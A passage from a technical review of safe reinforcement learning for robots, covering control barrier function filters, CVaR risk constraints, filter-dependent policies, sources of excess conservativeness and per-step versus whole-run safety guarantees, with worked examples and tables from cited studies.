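With deterministic policies, a learned critic may still leave a slope that the actor can follow, because the critic has errors near the limit and is rarely perfectly flat. The gradient through a differentiable filter has no such errors, so it is exactly zero in the direction that a constraint blocks. When several constraints bind at once, the gradient disappears in more directions. If one wall limits a robot's forward speed and another limits its sideways speed, a proposed action that exceeds both limits has no gradient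 in either direction.

Markgraf and colleagues report that aliasing did more damage in their experiments when the filter was part of the policy, but that with suitable remedies this design could match or beat the other design. Emam and colleagues found the opposite for unmodified designs in their car-following task, where the agent with the differentiable layer learned much faster. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Emam and colleagues used soft actor-critic, which Markgraf and colleagues' theory does not cover, and their ordinary filter made abrupt corrections that may have hindered learning more than the missing gradient did.

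When the filter is part of the environment, the usual remedy is to penalize its corrections, as in *CBF-RL*, often by subtracting w‖u − u_safe‖² from the reward. When the filter is a differentiable part of the policy, researchers often add a similar term to the policy's training loss. That term covers only the current correction, whereas a reward penalty also counts later ones. For example, only the reward penalty would train a robot to stay out of a narrow corridor where the filter would correct it at every step. Markgraf and colleagues therefore propose adding a second critic that predicts future corrections, so that the differentiable design also accounts for them.

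### Updating around the deployed policy

An older remedy changes the policy that training starts from. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, presented their method as the first to combine CBF-based controllers with model-free reinforcement learning, which learns a policy without a model of the machine. They noticed that an ordinary filter leaves the agent improving a policy the machine never runs. Their solution was to add all earlier corrections to the next proposal:

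proposal in round k = network output + corrections from rounds 0 to k − 1

At the wall, the network outputs 3 m/s in the first round and the filter corrects it by −1 m/s. In the next round, the same output gives a proposal of 2 m/s. If the agent explores around that speed, about half of its proposals fall below the limit, so it can learn that 1.5 m/s is better.

Recomputing every past correction would mean keeping every past network, so Cheng and colleagues train one extra network to imitate the sum of those corrections. The filter still checks the final action, so errors in this network do not affect safety, but they mean the theoretical bound on performance may no longer hold. That bound was already weak because it applies to the policy before its latest correction and only limits how far the return may fall in one round. With a discount factor of 0.99, the permitted fall is 19,800 times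 the largest expected advantage, multiplied by the permitted size of a policy change.

Cheng and colleagues added the barrier method to two standard algorithms, TRPO and DDPG, and tested both combinations on a simulated pendulum and on the fourth car in a line of five. The pendulum model overstated mass and length by 40%. Even so, both combinations quickly came close to the best possible return on the pendulum and never left the safe set. The algorithms alone sometimes did as well, but less reliably and more slowly. In the car task, TRPO learned faster with the barrier than without it. DDPG failed to find a good policy with or without the barrier, although the barrier kept the cars apart during training.

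The combined methods added a barrier, a learned model of the dynamics and the accumulated corrections to the plain algorithms, so these curves do not show how much the remedy alone contributed. A run with the same barrier but updates around the raw proposal would have isolated the remedy's effect.

### Training a drone with the filter on

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues separate the parts of their method more carefully. They used PPO, an on-policy algorithm, to train a simulated quadrotor to fly a figure of eight whose ends lay slightly outside the permitted area. They ran five random seeds per method and tested each result from 100 starting points. Their predictive filter, which does not use a CBF, simulates the next 20 steps and checks that the drone can still reach a set of states known to be safe.

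One study tested every combination of three changes to training: filtering the actions, penalising the filter's corrections, and starting episodes only from states the filter could keep safe. Filtering nearly eliminated violations during training. The safe starts considerably improved both convergence and the final return, so part of the benefit did not come from correcting actions. All three together gave the best return and convergence.

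Runs with filtering and safe starts reached 80% of their final return ten times faster than standard training. They needed 2.5 times fewer interactions to pass a return of 200, out of a possible 250. However, each training step with all three changes took about five times as long, so passing 200 takes roughly twice the computing time of standard training. This is worthwhile for a real drone, where each flight is expensive, but not in a fast simulator. A CBF filter would usually need less computation than a predictive one.

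The next table compares standard training with all three changes together. The researchers tested every policy both with the filter and without it.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| Standard, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filtered, correction penalty 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
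| Filtered, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filtered, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filtered, correction penalty 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

With the filter on, the best filtered policy beat the best standard one by 3.8 points, while the standard deviation over seeds and starting points was about 14. Filtering changed how safely and quickly the drone learned but had little effect on how well it flew in the end.

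Tests on a real quadrotor, with five flights per method, gave a similar result. The standard policy scored 263.5 out of 375 without a penalty and 311.7 with a violation penalty of 1. The best filtered policy scored 316.1, so adding the penalty achieved most of the improvement without filtering during training.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why filtering need not reduce final performance. A robot and its filter form a new environment in which every policy is safe. If the filter allows every action after which the robot can still stay safe, this environment retains the best safe policy. An algorithm that finds the optimum there has therefore found the best safe policy without having to handle safety itself.

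That argument holds only if the filter is ideal and the algorithm reaches the optimum. A barrier with γ = 0.2 is not ideal, because it prevents the robot from driving at 3 m/s one metre from the wall even if its brakes could easily stop it in time. The theorem also concerns only the best policy, so it does not rule out the problems that aliasing causes during learning.

### A policy that leans on its filter

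In the last four rows of the drone table, the return without the filter depends almost entirely on the correction penalty. With a penalty of 1, the policy had the best return of all when filtered, but lost 85% of it when the filter was off. With a penalty of 10, the average return did not fall when the filter was off, but its standard deviation rose from 14 to 50, so some flights still went badly. All the policies violated constraints without the filter.

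Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Guardrails*, studied this dependence with an actual CBF. Their simulated robot moved at 0.2 m/s around an arena 1.5 m wide and had to reach a goal without touching an obstacle. The agent, trained with soft actor-critic, chose only how sharply to turn. They compared the plain algorithm with three ways of adding a CBF: correcting the agent's actions, rewarding the agent for agreeing with the CBF, and blending the agent's action with the CBF's while gradually reducing the CBF's share to zero. They trained each version for 5 million steps with 10 seeds, and regularly tested it with and without the CBF.

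The plain algorithm did not learn to reach the goal, even when the researchers switched the CBF on after training. The agent trained with the CBF learned to do so quickly and earned the most reward after about a million steps. Without the CBF, this agent drove straight through the obstacle. Its critic gave high values to positions inside the obstacle when the robot faced the goal, because its training data included nothing about what happens there.

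The blended version learned to reach the goal first and to avoid the obstacle later. By the end of training, it earned the maximum reward with or without the CBF, and the robot hardly ever came close enough to the obstacle to activate the CBF. An agent can therefore avoid depending on a filter, but with this method the protection fades before the agent has learned to do without it. Guerrier and colleagues say that this gradual exposure to danger taught the agent to recover from collisions, which makes the method more suitable for a simulator than for training on real hardware.

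The size of the filter's advantage is partly due to the task. The agent lost 10 points for a collision and earned 10 for reaching the goal, and a collision did not end the episode. If the agent lost 10 points for each step in contact, as the paper's description of continuous negative rewards suggests, two such steps would outweigh the goal. Long contacts early in training would then make it hard for the agent to learn that the goal is worth reaching. A filter helps greatly under such a reward, and would probably help less if a crash ended the episode.

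The version with the CBF reward learned neither part of the task, and Guerrier and colleagues conclude that reward signals alone hinder learning. This conflicts with *CBF-RL*, where a barrier penalty without a filter greatly raised the success rate. An error in the reward may explain the conflict. Guerrier and colleagues describe a penalty for departing from the CBF's action, but their printed formula is positive and grows with the departure, so it would reward the agent for departing. If the code uses the same sign, the failure is not evidence about barrier penalties.

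The CBF in this study also acted only once the robot was within 45 cm of the obstacle. An ordinary CBF-QP starts limiting the approach from further away, so its corrections would usually begin more gently.

### When the limit moves during training

A fixed filter at least gives the agent a stable environment, whereas a filter with a learned risk estimate changes the environment as the estimate changes. Suppose the CVaR filter from the running example, with β = 0.05, at first overestimates how much the wheels slip and corrects itself as data arrive. At one metre from the wall, a proposal of 1.5 m/s then has a different result after each correction.

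| Estimated standard deviation of slip | Speed limit | Executed speed | Predicted next gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cm | 0.35 m/s | 0.35 m/s | 0.97 m |
| 5 cm | 0.97 m/s | 0.97 m/s | 0.90 m |
| 2 cm | 1.59 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 0.85 m |

An off-policy algorithm that stores proposed actions records all three outcomes under the same state and action. Its critic learns their average, which is wrong for the current filter. Storing executed actions avoids this, because a record of driving at 0.97 m/s remains true even if the limit later changes. On-policy algorithms discard old data, so the problem affects them less.

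The experiments do not show how much this matters in practice. The filter of Cheng and colleagues changed in this way as its model improved after every round, and the agent still learned the pendulum task quickly. But they did not train an agent with a frozen model for comparison. In DiffCVaR, the same updates change both the driving policy and the risk levels that set its constraint.

*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) deals with the problem by learning safety faster than performance. The method uses a list of safe states instead of a barrier, with no function h, margin or filter. It has two controllers, an emergency control to keep the system in those states and a regular control to minimise the average running cost.

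Over a long run, the probability of remaining safe for n steps shrinks roughly like Λⁿ, where Λ is the long-run probability of staying safe from one step to the next. The emergency control is chosen to make Λ as large as possible. If the chance of leaving the safe states is 1% at every step, Λ is 0.99 and the system has a 37% chance of staying safe for 100 steps. If the emergency control halves the chance of leaving, that probability rises to 61%.

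This becomes an exponential risk criterion through a change of bookkeeping. Let d be the probability that the next state is safe, given the current state and both actions. Then

ln Λ = lim (1/n) ln E[exp(ln d₀ + ln d₁ + … + ln dₙ₋₁)] as n → ∞

where the expectation is over a modified process that always moves to a safe state. The exponential turns the sum of logarithms back into a product, the chance of surviving all n steps along one path, and the expectation averages over paths. The formula resembles entropic risk, but it adds no caution of its own, since Λ is simply the long-run survival rate. The caution comes from a different part of the design, in which the emergency control prepares for the worst action that the regular control could take.

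The agent does not know d, so it learns from whether each step ends in a safe state. It updates its safety estimates with step sizes a(n) and the regular control with step sizes b(n), where b(n)/a(n) approaches zero. The regular control therefore learns as though the safety estimates were fixed, and it gives more weight to next states from which long-term survival is likely. Step sizes of about 1/n for a(n) and 1/(n ln n) for b(n) would satisfy this condition, but after a million updates b(n) is still only about 14 times smaller than a(n), so the separation develops slowly.

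Lin and colleagues prove that the fast safety estimates converge to a unique solution with probability 1. If some emergency policy can keep every next state safe whatever the regular control does, the limiting policy stays safe forever with probability 1. They state that this guarantee does not cover exploration or a policy obtained after finite training. Their algorithm ends an episode when the system leaves the safe states, so training does not avoid failures.

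The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and that every state-action pair keeps recurring at a positive rate during training. It also assumes that the system can get from any safe state to any other under every policy. A robot that is allowed to stand still violates this last assumption unless random slips keep moving it. The tables also grow quickly with the number of state variables. A quadrotor has 12, and dividing each into only ten levels gives a trillion states. Lin and colleagues tested their method on a grid world and a simulated car task with a fixed layout. Their work supports the idea of learning safety faster than performance for neural networks on larger machines, but its convergence theorem does not apply there.

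### Fifty episodes out of a thousand

An agent that maximises the CVaR of its return at β = 0.05 learns from only the worst 50 of every 1,000 episodes. If returns vary about as much in the tail as they do overall, an average over 50 episodes has 4.5 times the sampling error of an average over 1,000. To learn from 1,000 episodes, the agent has to run 20,000.

Besides the shortage of data, CVaR can stay the same while the agent improves. Suppose that early in training the robot touches the wall in 300 of 1,000 episodes, and that each contact scores −100. The worst 50 episodes all score −100, so CVaR is −100 and the returns in the tail don't distinguish better behaviour from worse. If the agent cuts contacts to 100, CVaR is still −100. It starts to rise only when there are fewer than 50 contacts, so the agent gets no credit for most of the improvement it needs to make.

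A barrier could help here because, if a filter prevents contact, the worst 50 episodes are slow trips of different durations, and the agent can learn from the differences. But a CVaR objective would then reduce delays rather than improve safety. Zhang's hedging method combines a barrier with CVaR in this way, and gradually tightening β lets its early updates use more outcomes.

The arithmetic is correct, but we cannot tell from it how much CVaR slows a real training run. Cheng, Pizarro Bejarano, Guerrier and their colleagues all trained agents on expected return, so their curves do not measure this slowdown. The objection also applies only to CVaR as a training objective. Inside a barrier constraint, CVaR is computed from a model of the noise at each step, and fitting that model uses every episode.

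### Blending instead of switching

An agent can also avoid a sudden override if the safe action takes over gradually. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, do this in a method called AutoSafe. The machine carries out

u = (1 − λ) u_proposed + λ u_backup

where u_backup comes from a fixed safe controller. The weight λ is 0 in clearly safe states and rises to 1 at the boundary. A learned sharpness parameter p sets how late the rise comes. With p = 5, λ is 0.08 halfway to the boundary and 0.36 four-fifths of the way.

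If the backup action is to stand still and λ is 0.36, proposals of 2 and 3 m/s become 1.3 and 1.9 m/s. Because the results differ, the agent can still learn which proposal is better. The gradient and the agent's random exploration are both multiplied by 1 − λ, so they shrink as danger approaches. At the boundary, λ is 1, so the proposal has no effect and the gradient is zero again.

Cao and colleagues' design began with a risk signal, the probability of a negative margin. They first derive the smallest λ that keeps this probability below a limit. Suppose the robot one metre from the wall proposes 1.8 m/s on average, with a random spread of 0.2 m/s for exploration. Its margin has a mean of 2 cm and a standard deviation of 2 cm, and standing still would give 20 cm. Limiting the probability of a negative margin to 5% requires λ = 0.06, which lowers the average speed to 1.7 m/s. However, they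 consider the standard deviation too unreliable to estimate during training. To make learning steadier, the version they tested keeps the same structure but drops the tail probability and uses only the current state's safety margin and the learned p.

The researchers' most direct test of abrupt switching required an agent to hold a cart and its pole at a target position. The comparison method, Simplex, hands control entirely to a backup controller at a fixed threshold. The backup always steered towards position zero, and the researchers placed the target 0, 0.1 or 0.2 m away. With the target at 0.1 or 0.2 m, the Simplex agent's number of interventions stopped falling after about 20,000 steps, just as its critic's error rose sharply. The blended agent kept relying less on the backup.

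This is good evidence that a filter can destabilise a critic, but Simplex changes the agent's actions more drastically than a CBF-QP does. When Simplex intervenes, the executed action does not depend on the agent's proposal. A CBF-QP with one constraint removes only the part of the proposal that points towards danger, so the agent can still learn from the rest.

Cao and colleagues also compared AutoSafe with a CBF filter and other methods on four simulated tasks, with five seeds each. Three of the tasks are shown here.

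| Method | Cart-pole return | Violations | Quadrotor return | Violations | Four-legged robot return | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 478.6 | 74 | 0.6 | 2,437 | 601.5 | 1,896 |
| Simplex | 384.5 | 0 | 17.5 | 50 | 1,880.5 | 0.2 |
| CBF filter | 448.2 | 44 | 132.4 | 877 | 12.9 | 17,502 |
| AutoSafe | 477.7 | 0 | 740.8 | 0 | 2,015.2 | 0 |

AutoSafe's lead on the quadrotor is very large. On the four-legged robot, its lead over Simplex is small compared with the standard deviations of 758 and 462, so Simplex's abrupt switching did no clear harm. The CBF results are hard to use as evidence about barriers. The CBF filter had nine times as many violations on the same robot as the agent with no safety method, so whatever barrier it used did not keep the robot in its safe set. A filter that intervenes often and still fails would disturb learning for reasons that don't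 apply to a valid barrier.

Blending the agent's action with a backup does not by itself make training safe. Another method in the comparison did this, choosing the weight for task performance alone, and averaged 47,150 violations on the quadrotor. AutoSafe also learns its blending weight, p, from the reward, but its safety comes from a hard rule that gives the backup full control at the boundary.

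### Separating the barrier from the risk signal

Researchers have measured the drop in performance when a filter is removed, the near absence of violations while a suitable filter is on, and the stalled learning under Simplex. Markgraf and colleagues have also measured the effects of aliasing. Three other claims are supported by argument rather than measurement: that accumulating corrections helps, that a moving risk estimate does harm, and that learning is slow under a CVaR objective. Nearly all of the measurements concern filters without a tail measure, so they provide much more evidence about barriers than about risk signals.

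DiffCVaR's ablation comes closest to testing how barriers and risk signals each affect learning, but removing the safety layer removed both at once, so their effects can't be separated. A better experiment would train agents with no filter, with a plain barrier and with a CVaR barrier, and keep the observations, reward and stored action the same. The plain barrier would need extra clearance to make the two filters equally strict on average. Otherwise, any difference between their results might arise only because one filter was stricter.

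The noise would also have to vary from place to place. If slips have a standard deviation of 5 cm everywhere, the CVaR barrier at β = 0.05 is identical to a plain barrier with 10.3 cm subtracted from the next gap, so the risk signal cannot have a separate effect. With dry and wet floors, the CVaR barrier can be stricter where the floor is wet. Comparing an agent whose noise estimate is frozen with one whose estimate updates during training would measure the harm from a moving limit. Training each of these agents once on expected return and once on CVaR would measure the harm from the tail objective.

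Such an experiment would need more seeds than the five or ten used in the studies here. If the standard deviation of 14 in the drone study came entirely from differences between seeds, detecting a 4-point difference between two methods at two standard errors would take about 100 seeds per method.

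## Where excess caution comes from and how it is reduced

Conservativeness is the performance a safety method loses, or the safe actions it blocks, because it is more cautious than the stated risk requires. Researchers measure it by lost return, extra travel time, the share of safe actions a filter blocks, and deadlock, where the robot stops permanently although a safe path exists. They can also compare the permitted failure rate with the observed one.

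A filter can have a low collision rate without being too cautious. Suppose it allows a 5% chance of a negative barrier margin at each step, but the robot drives at that limit in only one step out of fifty. Negative margins will then occur in about 0.1% of steps, even if the filter is no stricter than it should be. Collisions will be rarer still, because a negative margin usually leaves the robot some distance from the wall.

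*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) shows how much a collision rate can leave out. A world model is a network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, called a latent, and predicts how the latent will change. The filters in this study read a latent and either accept a planned action or brake. They use no barrier function. The actions come from a fixed planner that steers a ball through a maze with a block that appears only in the camera image. Mootz and colleagues set every filter to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

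| What the filter reads | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Runs stopped short | Runs ending in contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 72% | 0% | 48% |
| True state | 25.9% | 74% | 22% | 3% |
| World model's latent | 30.2% | 39% | 61% | 4% |
| Latent trained partly on safety labels | 31.8% | 32% | 68% | 1% |
| Latent of a separate safety encoder | 19.4% | 72% | 22% | 7% |

(The shares of goals reached and runs stopped cover only the runs in which the block left the goal reachable.)

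The filter on the true state reached nearly twice as many goals as the filter on the world model's latent, with almost the same contact rate. The latent no longer represented the block. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the latent's filter never distinguished the safe scene from the unsafe one, so it could reject the unsafe action only by rejecting the safe one too.

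Mootz and colleagues measure this by grouping similar latents and actions into cells and calculating the fraction of safe actions that share a cell with an unsafe one. This fraction was 96–97% for the world model's latent and 44–46% for the separate encoder. They prove that a filter with one decision per cell must refuse at least this fraction of safe actions to catch every unsafe action in the data. The trained filters refused a smaller fraction because they can decide differently within a cell.

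The separate encoder's advantage comes partly from allowing more risk, since its runs ended in contact more often than the other filters' runs. The filters had the same 2% rate on recorded random actions, but the planner's actions were different.

### Five causes at the wall

For the robot with Gaussian wheel slips, the CVaR filter permits a speed v at a gap g if

0.1v ≤ γg − κσ

where σ is the standard deviation of the slip and κ is the number of standard deviations that the risk measure requires. The speed limit reaches zero at a gap of κσ/γ, so this is where the robot stops. The table changes one setting at a time. Its last column gives the chance that the next gap is below 0.8 m if the robot drives at the limit and the true slips have a standard deviation of 5 cm.

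| Setting | Speed limit at 1 m | Gap where the robot stops | Chance of a next gap below 0.8 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.2, β = 0.05, σ = 0.05 m | 0.97 m/s | 0.52 m | 2.0% |
| γ = 0.1 | −0.03 m/s | 1.03 m | 0.002% |
| β = 0.01 | 0.67 m/s | 0.67 m | 0.4% |
| Worst-case CVaR | −0.18 m/s | 1.09 m | 0.0007% |
| σ overestimated as 0.10 m | −0.06 m/s | 1.03 m | 0.002% |
| β split among 20 obstacles | 0.45 m/s | 0.78 m | 0.1% |

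A small decay rate γ makes every other cause worse because, with noise, the distance at which the robot stops is inversely proportional to γ, so halving γ doubles it. Without noise, a small γ only delays the robot's arrival.

A small β is excess caution only if the designer would have accepted more risk. *AnySafe* (2025) shows the effect of a comparable setting, the calibration level, in a filter for a robot that sweeps objects. When the researchers replayed 15 action sequences at levels of 0.1 and 0.01, the filter intervened earlier and kept the objects further from the forbidden region at the stricter level.

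Under Gaussian noise, a CVaR constraint at β = 0.05 permits only about a 2% failure rate. A designer who wants to allow 5% can set β to about 0.125, which raises the speed limit at one metre to 1.18 m/s.

Distribution-free bounds, such as the worst-case CVaR in *A Risk-Aware Control*, assume nothing about the shape of the noise, so most of their allowance is unnecessary if the noise is Gaussian. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control Barrier Function using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2023) instead protects against every distribution close to a set of recorded samples. In one case its estimate equals the worst sample, which the paper describes as a likely cause of conservatism. Whether it is depends on the number of samples. For Gaussian noise, the worst of 20 samples is on average 1.87 standard deviations from the mean, which is less than the 2.06 that CVaR requires at β = 0.05, while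 the worst of 1,000 is on average 3.24 away.

If the true noise σ is 0.05 m but the filter uses 0.10 m, the permitted speed at one metre falls from 0.97 m/s to −0.06 m/s, so the robot has to back away from a wall it could have approached safely. Underestimating the noise is more dangerous, because if the filter uses 0.05 m and the true value is 0.10 m, the chance of a negative margin is 15% instead of 2%. A designer who is unsure of σ therefore has good reason to guess high.

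The last row comes from a union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate chances. To keep the total at 5% for 20 obstacles, a designer can give each a β of 0.0025. The bound is nearly exact if the obstacles move independently, because 20 chances of 0.25% combine to 4.9%. But if one slip of the robot's wheels would cause all 20 failures at once, the combined chance is only 0.25%. An equal split also wastes most of the 5% on distant obstacles.

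Union bounds are especially conservative when combined with distribution-free bounds. At β = 0.0025, worst-case CVaR requires a margin of 20 standard deviations, so the robot stops five metres from the wall.

### One slip, several safety margins

Designers often respond to the same uncertainty in more than one place. For example, a designer may add 10 cm of extra clearance around a wall because the wheels slip, when the agent has also learned from training on a risk-averse objective to leave another 5 cm at each step.

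| Response to slips of 5 cm | Speed at 1 m | Chance of a next gap below 0.8 m |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR constraint at β = 0.05 | 0.97 m/s | 2.0% |
| With 10 cm of clearance | 0.77 m/s | 0.7% |
| With clearance and a risk-averse agent | 0.27 m/s | 0.03% |

β is still 5% in the code, but the robot drives at about a quarter of the speed the constraint alone would allow, and the chance of a negative margin is less than a hundredth of β.

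Adding separate safety margins can be overly cautious even when they cover different uncertainties. If wheel slip and sensor error are independent and each contributes a standard deviation of 5 cm, their combined standard deviation is 7.1 cm. A CVaR constraint on the combined error requires a margin of 14.6 cm, while separate margins for the two errors add up to 20.6 cm.

An extra layer can still be useful. In DiffCVaR, Wang and colleagues let the learned margin increase the required obstacle distance to about two and a half times its normal value. This margin helped more than the learned risk levels did.

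### Loosening the barrier when no action is left

A car's accelerator takes two steps to affect a barrier based on position, and random disturbances enter at both steps. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safe Control of Nonlinear Systems* (Liu and Belta, 2025) applies CVaR to a condition that spans all the steps until the action takes effect.

They also multiply the barrier by a positive variable a, which the controller can change at each step. For a one-step barrier without noise, the inequality becomes

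h(next) ≥ (a_now / a_next)(1 − γ) h(now)

When the controller raises a, the next value of h is allowed to be lower. With γ = 0.2, raising a by 25% lowers the share of the gap that must remain at the next step from 80% to 64%, as though γ were 0.36. For the robot with 5 cm slips, this raises the speed limit at one metre from 0.97 to 2.57 m/s. The usual safety argument still holds because a stays positive.

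Liu and Belta tested the method on one simulated vehicle that had to drive around a circular obstacle. They compared it with a CVaR barrier without the extra variable and with a barrier that ignored noise. Under the original limits on steering and force, only the adaptive method found a permitted action at every step. After they widened the limits for the other two methods, the CVaR barrier also kept the vehicle clear at β = 0.1. The vehicle entered the obstacle with the barrier that ignored noise, and also with the adaptive method when β was too large.

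This supports the claim that the method leaves the controller more options. The paper also claims that the method is less conservative than standard robust designs, but it tested no worst-case controller and compared plotted trajectories rather than results from many runs. The design also counts some caution twice, because CVaR appears in both the constraint and the cost that the controller minimises. The effect is probably small, since CVaR has a weight of 1 in the cost, while most of the other weights are in the thousands. The method uses an optimiser with a known model to choose each action, and has no learning agent.

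### A strict filter for a few steps

*Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed, 2025) describes a controller that uses a permissive filter for most of the drive. This filter ignores uncertainty about pedestrians' positions and can violate the barrier inequality, subject to a penalty. A monitor counts a step as bad if the barrier margin is below a chosen value δ. When the count over a short window reaches its limit, the controller switches to a strict CVaR filter.

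The monitor relies on the margin from good steps to offset a bad one. In the tests, it allowed at most one bad step in a five-step window. If the car starts the window in the safe set and four steps each have a margin of at least δ, the remaining step can violate the inequality by up to 3.8δ and the car will still be in the safe set at the end of the window.

Chang and colleagues tested two triggers for switching filters. The first switches as soon as the count reaches its limit, and the second switches only if the solver also finds no solution. The table covers 300 simulated runs per method, in which a car drove past three pedestrians whose positions were uncertain by up to 5 m in each direction. A run succeeded if the car always stayed more than 2.8 m from every pedestrian.

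| Filter | Success | Mean closest distance | Mean path error | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive only | 67% | 6.3 m | 3.9 m | 22 ms |
| Strict only | 98% | 11.3 m | 4.2 m | 56 ms |
| Monitor, bad steps | 96% | 8.3 m | 3.6 m | 26 ms |
| Monitor, bad steps and solver failure | 94% | 7.1 m | 3.2 m | 24 ms |

The desired distance was 5.8 m, so the strict filter kept the car almost twice as far away as necessary. With the monitor, the car came closer and followed its path better, although the strict filter was active in only about 1–3% of steps.

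However, the strict filter failed in 2% of runs, while the two monitored versions failed in 4% and 6%. With 300 runs, the difference between 2% and 4% could be due to chance, but the difference between 2% and 6% probably is not. The average distances and path errors also cover only successful runs, so they leave out the runs in which the car came too close.

Besides limiting CVaR, the strict filter requires every sampled combination of car and pedestrian positions to satisfy the barrier inequality. If every sample satisfies it, the average of the worst 5% does too, so the CVaR constraint adds nothing. The experiment therefore shows what a car gains when it doesn't have to satisfy the worst sampled case for most of its drive, but it provides little evidence about CVaR. A planner with a fixed model of the car proposed the actions, so this remedy has no learning agent either.

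### Deadlock in a narrow passage

A robot with only a rough estimate of its position may stay out of a gap it could fit through. The usual worst-case design enlarges every obstacle based on the largest position error and the steepest change in the barrier found anywhere. *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control* (van Dolderen, 2025), an MSc thesis at Delft, replaces both with local values.

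The method uses a smaller error bound where sensors locate the robot well. It also divides the map into cells, measures how steeply the barrier terms change within each, and uses only the measurements from cells the robot could reach in two steps. If the robot stops making progress near an obstacle, a supervisor discards the largest of these measurements and lowers the top speed. It reverses both changes once the robot has more room.

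Van Dolderen measures conservativeness as the width of the opening where the robot gets stuck minus the robot's diagonal size. Each design had three simulated runs in a corridor with increasingly narrow openings and three in a cluttered room.

| Design | Spare width, corridor | Spare width, cluttered room | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case error and steepness | 0.97 m | 1.08 m | No |
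| Local error bound only | 0.45 m | 0.41 m | No |
| Local error, local steepness and supervisor | 0.34 m | 0.34 m | Yes |

The local error bound accounts for most of the reduction in excess caution, but the robot needed the other changes to get through the corridor. The narrowest opening was 0.34 m wider than the robot's diagonal, so with the full method the robot may fit through tighter gaps than those in the test.

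Its benefit depends heavily on good sensors. When van Dolderen raised the highest noise level from 0.10 m to 0.15 or 0.20 m, the full method also deadlocked, even though the planned path was free of collisions. This is the same problem that doubling the noise caused in the wall example, now in a complete navigation task.

The measures of conservativeness can also move in opposite directions. When the supervisor had to wait longer between changes, it spent more time with reduced obstacle margins, but also more time at low speed. The trip took 43.7 s instead of 35.0 s.

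None of the runs in the table had a collision, but six runs per design are too few to establish a low failure rate. The worst-case guarantee applies only while the supervisor uses every steepness measurement. It also requires a firm limit on the position error, but the test used Gaussian noise, which has no such limit, and assumed one of three standard deviations. In two dimensions, 1.1% of errors exceed that limit where the noise estimate is exact, or about one every two seconds at 50 readings per second. Like the other two remedies, the method has no learning agent, so these results do not show how a policy would adapt to a barrier that loosens when progress stalls.

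### When CVaR is stricter than the worst case

Papers on risk measures often describe them as less conservative than worst-case design. For the same noise distribution, this is true by definition, because the average of the worst outcomes cannot be worse than the worst one. A CVaR constraint therefore permits every action that a worst-case constraint permits.

Using CVaR instead of the worst case may raise the speed limit only slightly. If the robot's slips are spread evenly between −8.7 and 8.7 cm, their standard deviation is 5 cm. At one metre, the worst-case speed limit is 1.13 m/s and the CVaR limit at β = 0.05 is 1.18 m/s. If the designer wrongly assumes that the slips are Gaussian with the same standard deviation, the CVaR limit falls to 0.97 m/s, which is more conservative than the worst-case limit.

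Heavy tails can also reverse the order, making CVaR more cautious than a worst-case design. When slips have no maximum size, a worst-case designer must assume one, such as three standard deviations. Suppose the slips again have a standard deviation of 5 cm but follow a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. Extreme values are much more common in this distribution than in a Gaussian. At β = 0.01, CVaR requires 20 cm of room, while the assumed worst case requires 15 cm. The extra caution is justified here because slips exceed the assumed maximum in 0.7% of steps.

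The experiments provide little direct evidence for the claim. Liu and Belta did not test a worst-case controller, and Chang and colleagues' CVaR filter was a sampled worst case. Liao and Yang compared the two approaches on their mining truck, but the results were mixed and partly contradictory.

A fair comparison would adjust each method until its observed failure rate matched a common target, then compare travel time, refused safe actions and deadlocks. Using the same β for each method is not enough, because the same β can produce very different failure rates. Mootz and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison by reporting refusals at seven calibration levels, and the difference between their filters depends on the level. At a 2% miss rate, the filter on the separate encoder refused about half as many safe actions as the filter on the world model's latent, but at 20% the two were practically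 equal.

The averages should include failed and deadlocked runs, and some tests should use noise that differs from the noise used for tuning. With learning agents, researchers would also have to train a separate agent for each filter, because an agent adapts to the filter it trains with. Matching the failure rates takes many runs. If two methods each fail about 2% of the time, estimating the difference to within one percentage point (two standard errors) takes about 1,600 runs per method.

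## What the safety guarantees cover

A paper may claim that a robot satisfies its constraint with 95% probability at each step, that it stays safe for a whole run with some probability, or that it rarely failed in tests. A robot can keep its chance of violating the constraint to 5% at every step and still have no useful guarantee for a ten-second trip. A clean test record doesn't prove either of the first two claims.

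### From one step to a whole run

Suppose the robot at the wall starts in the safe set. At each step, given that it has been safe so far, it satisfies the barrier inequality with probability at least 1 − β. Let S_k be the event that it is still safe after k steps. Then

P(S_K) = P(S_1) × P(S_2 | S_1) × … × P(S_K | S_(K−1)) ≥ (1 − β)^K

Every factor is at least 1 − β, because a robot in the safe set that satisfies the inequality remains there after the step. The steps do not have to be independent, since each factor already accounts for the past.

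| Limit per step β | Bound for 10 steps | Bound for 100 steps | Bound for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60% | 0.6% | 5 × 10⁻²³ |
| 0.01 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.0005 | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

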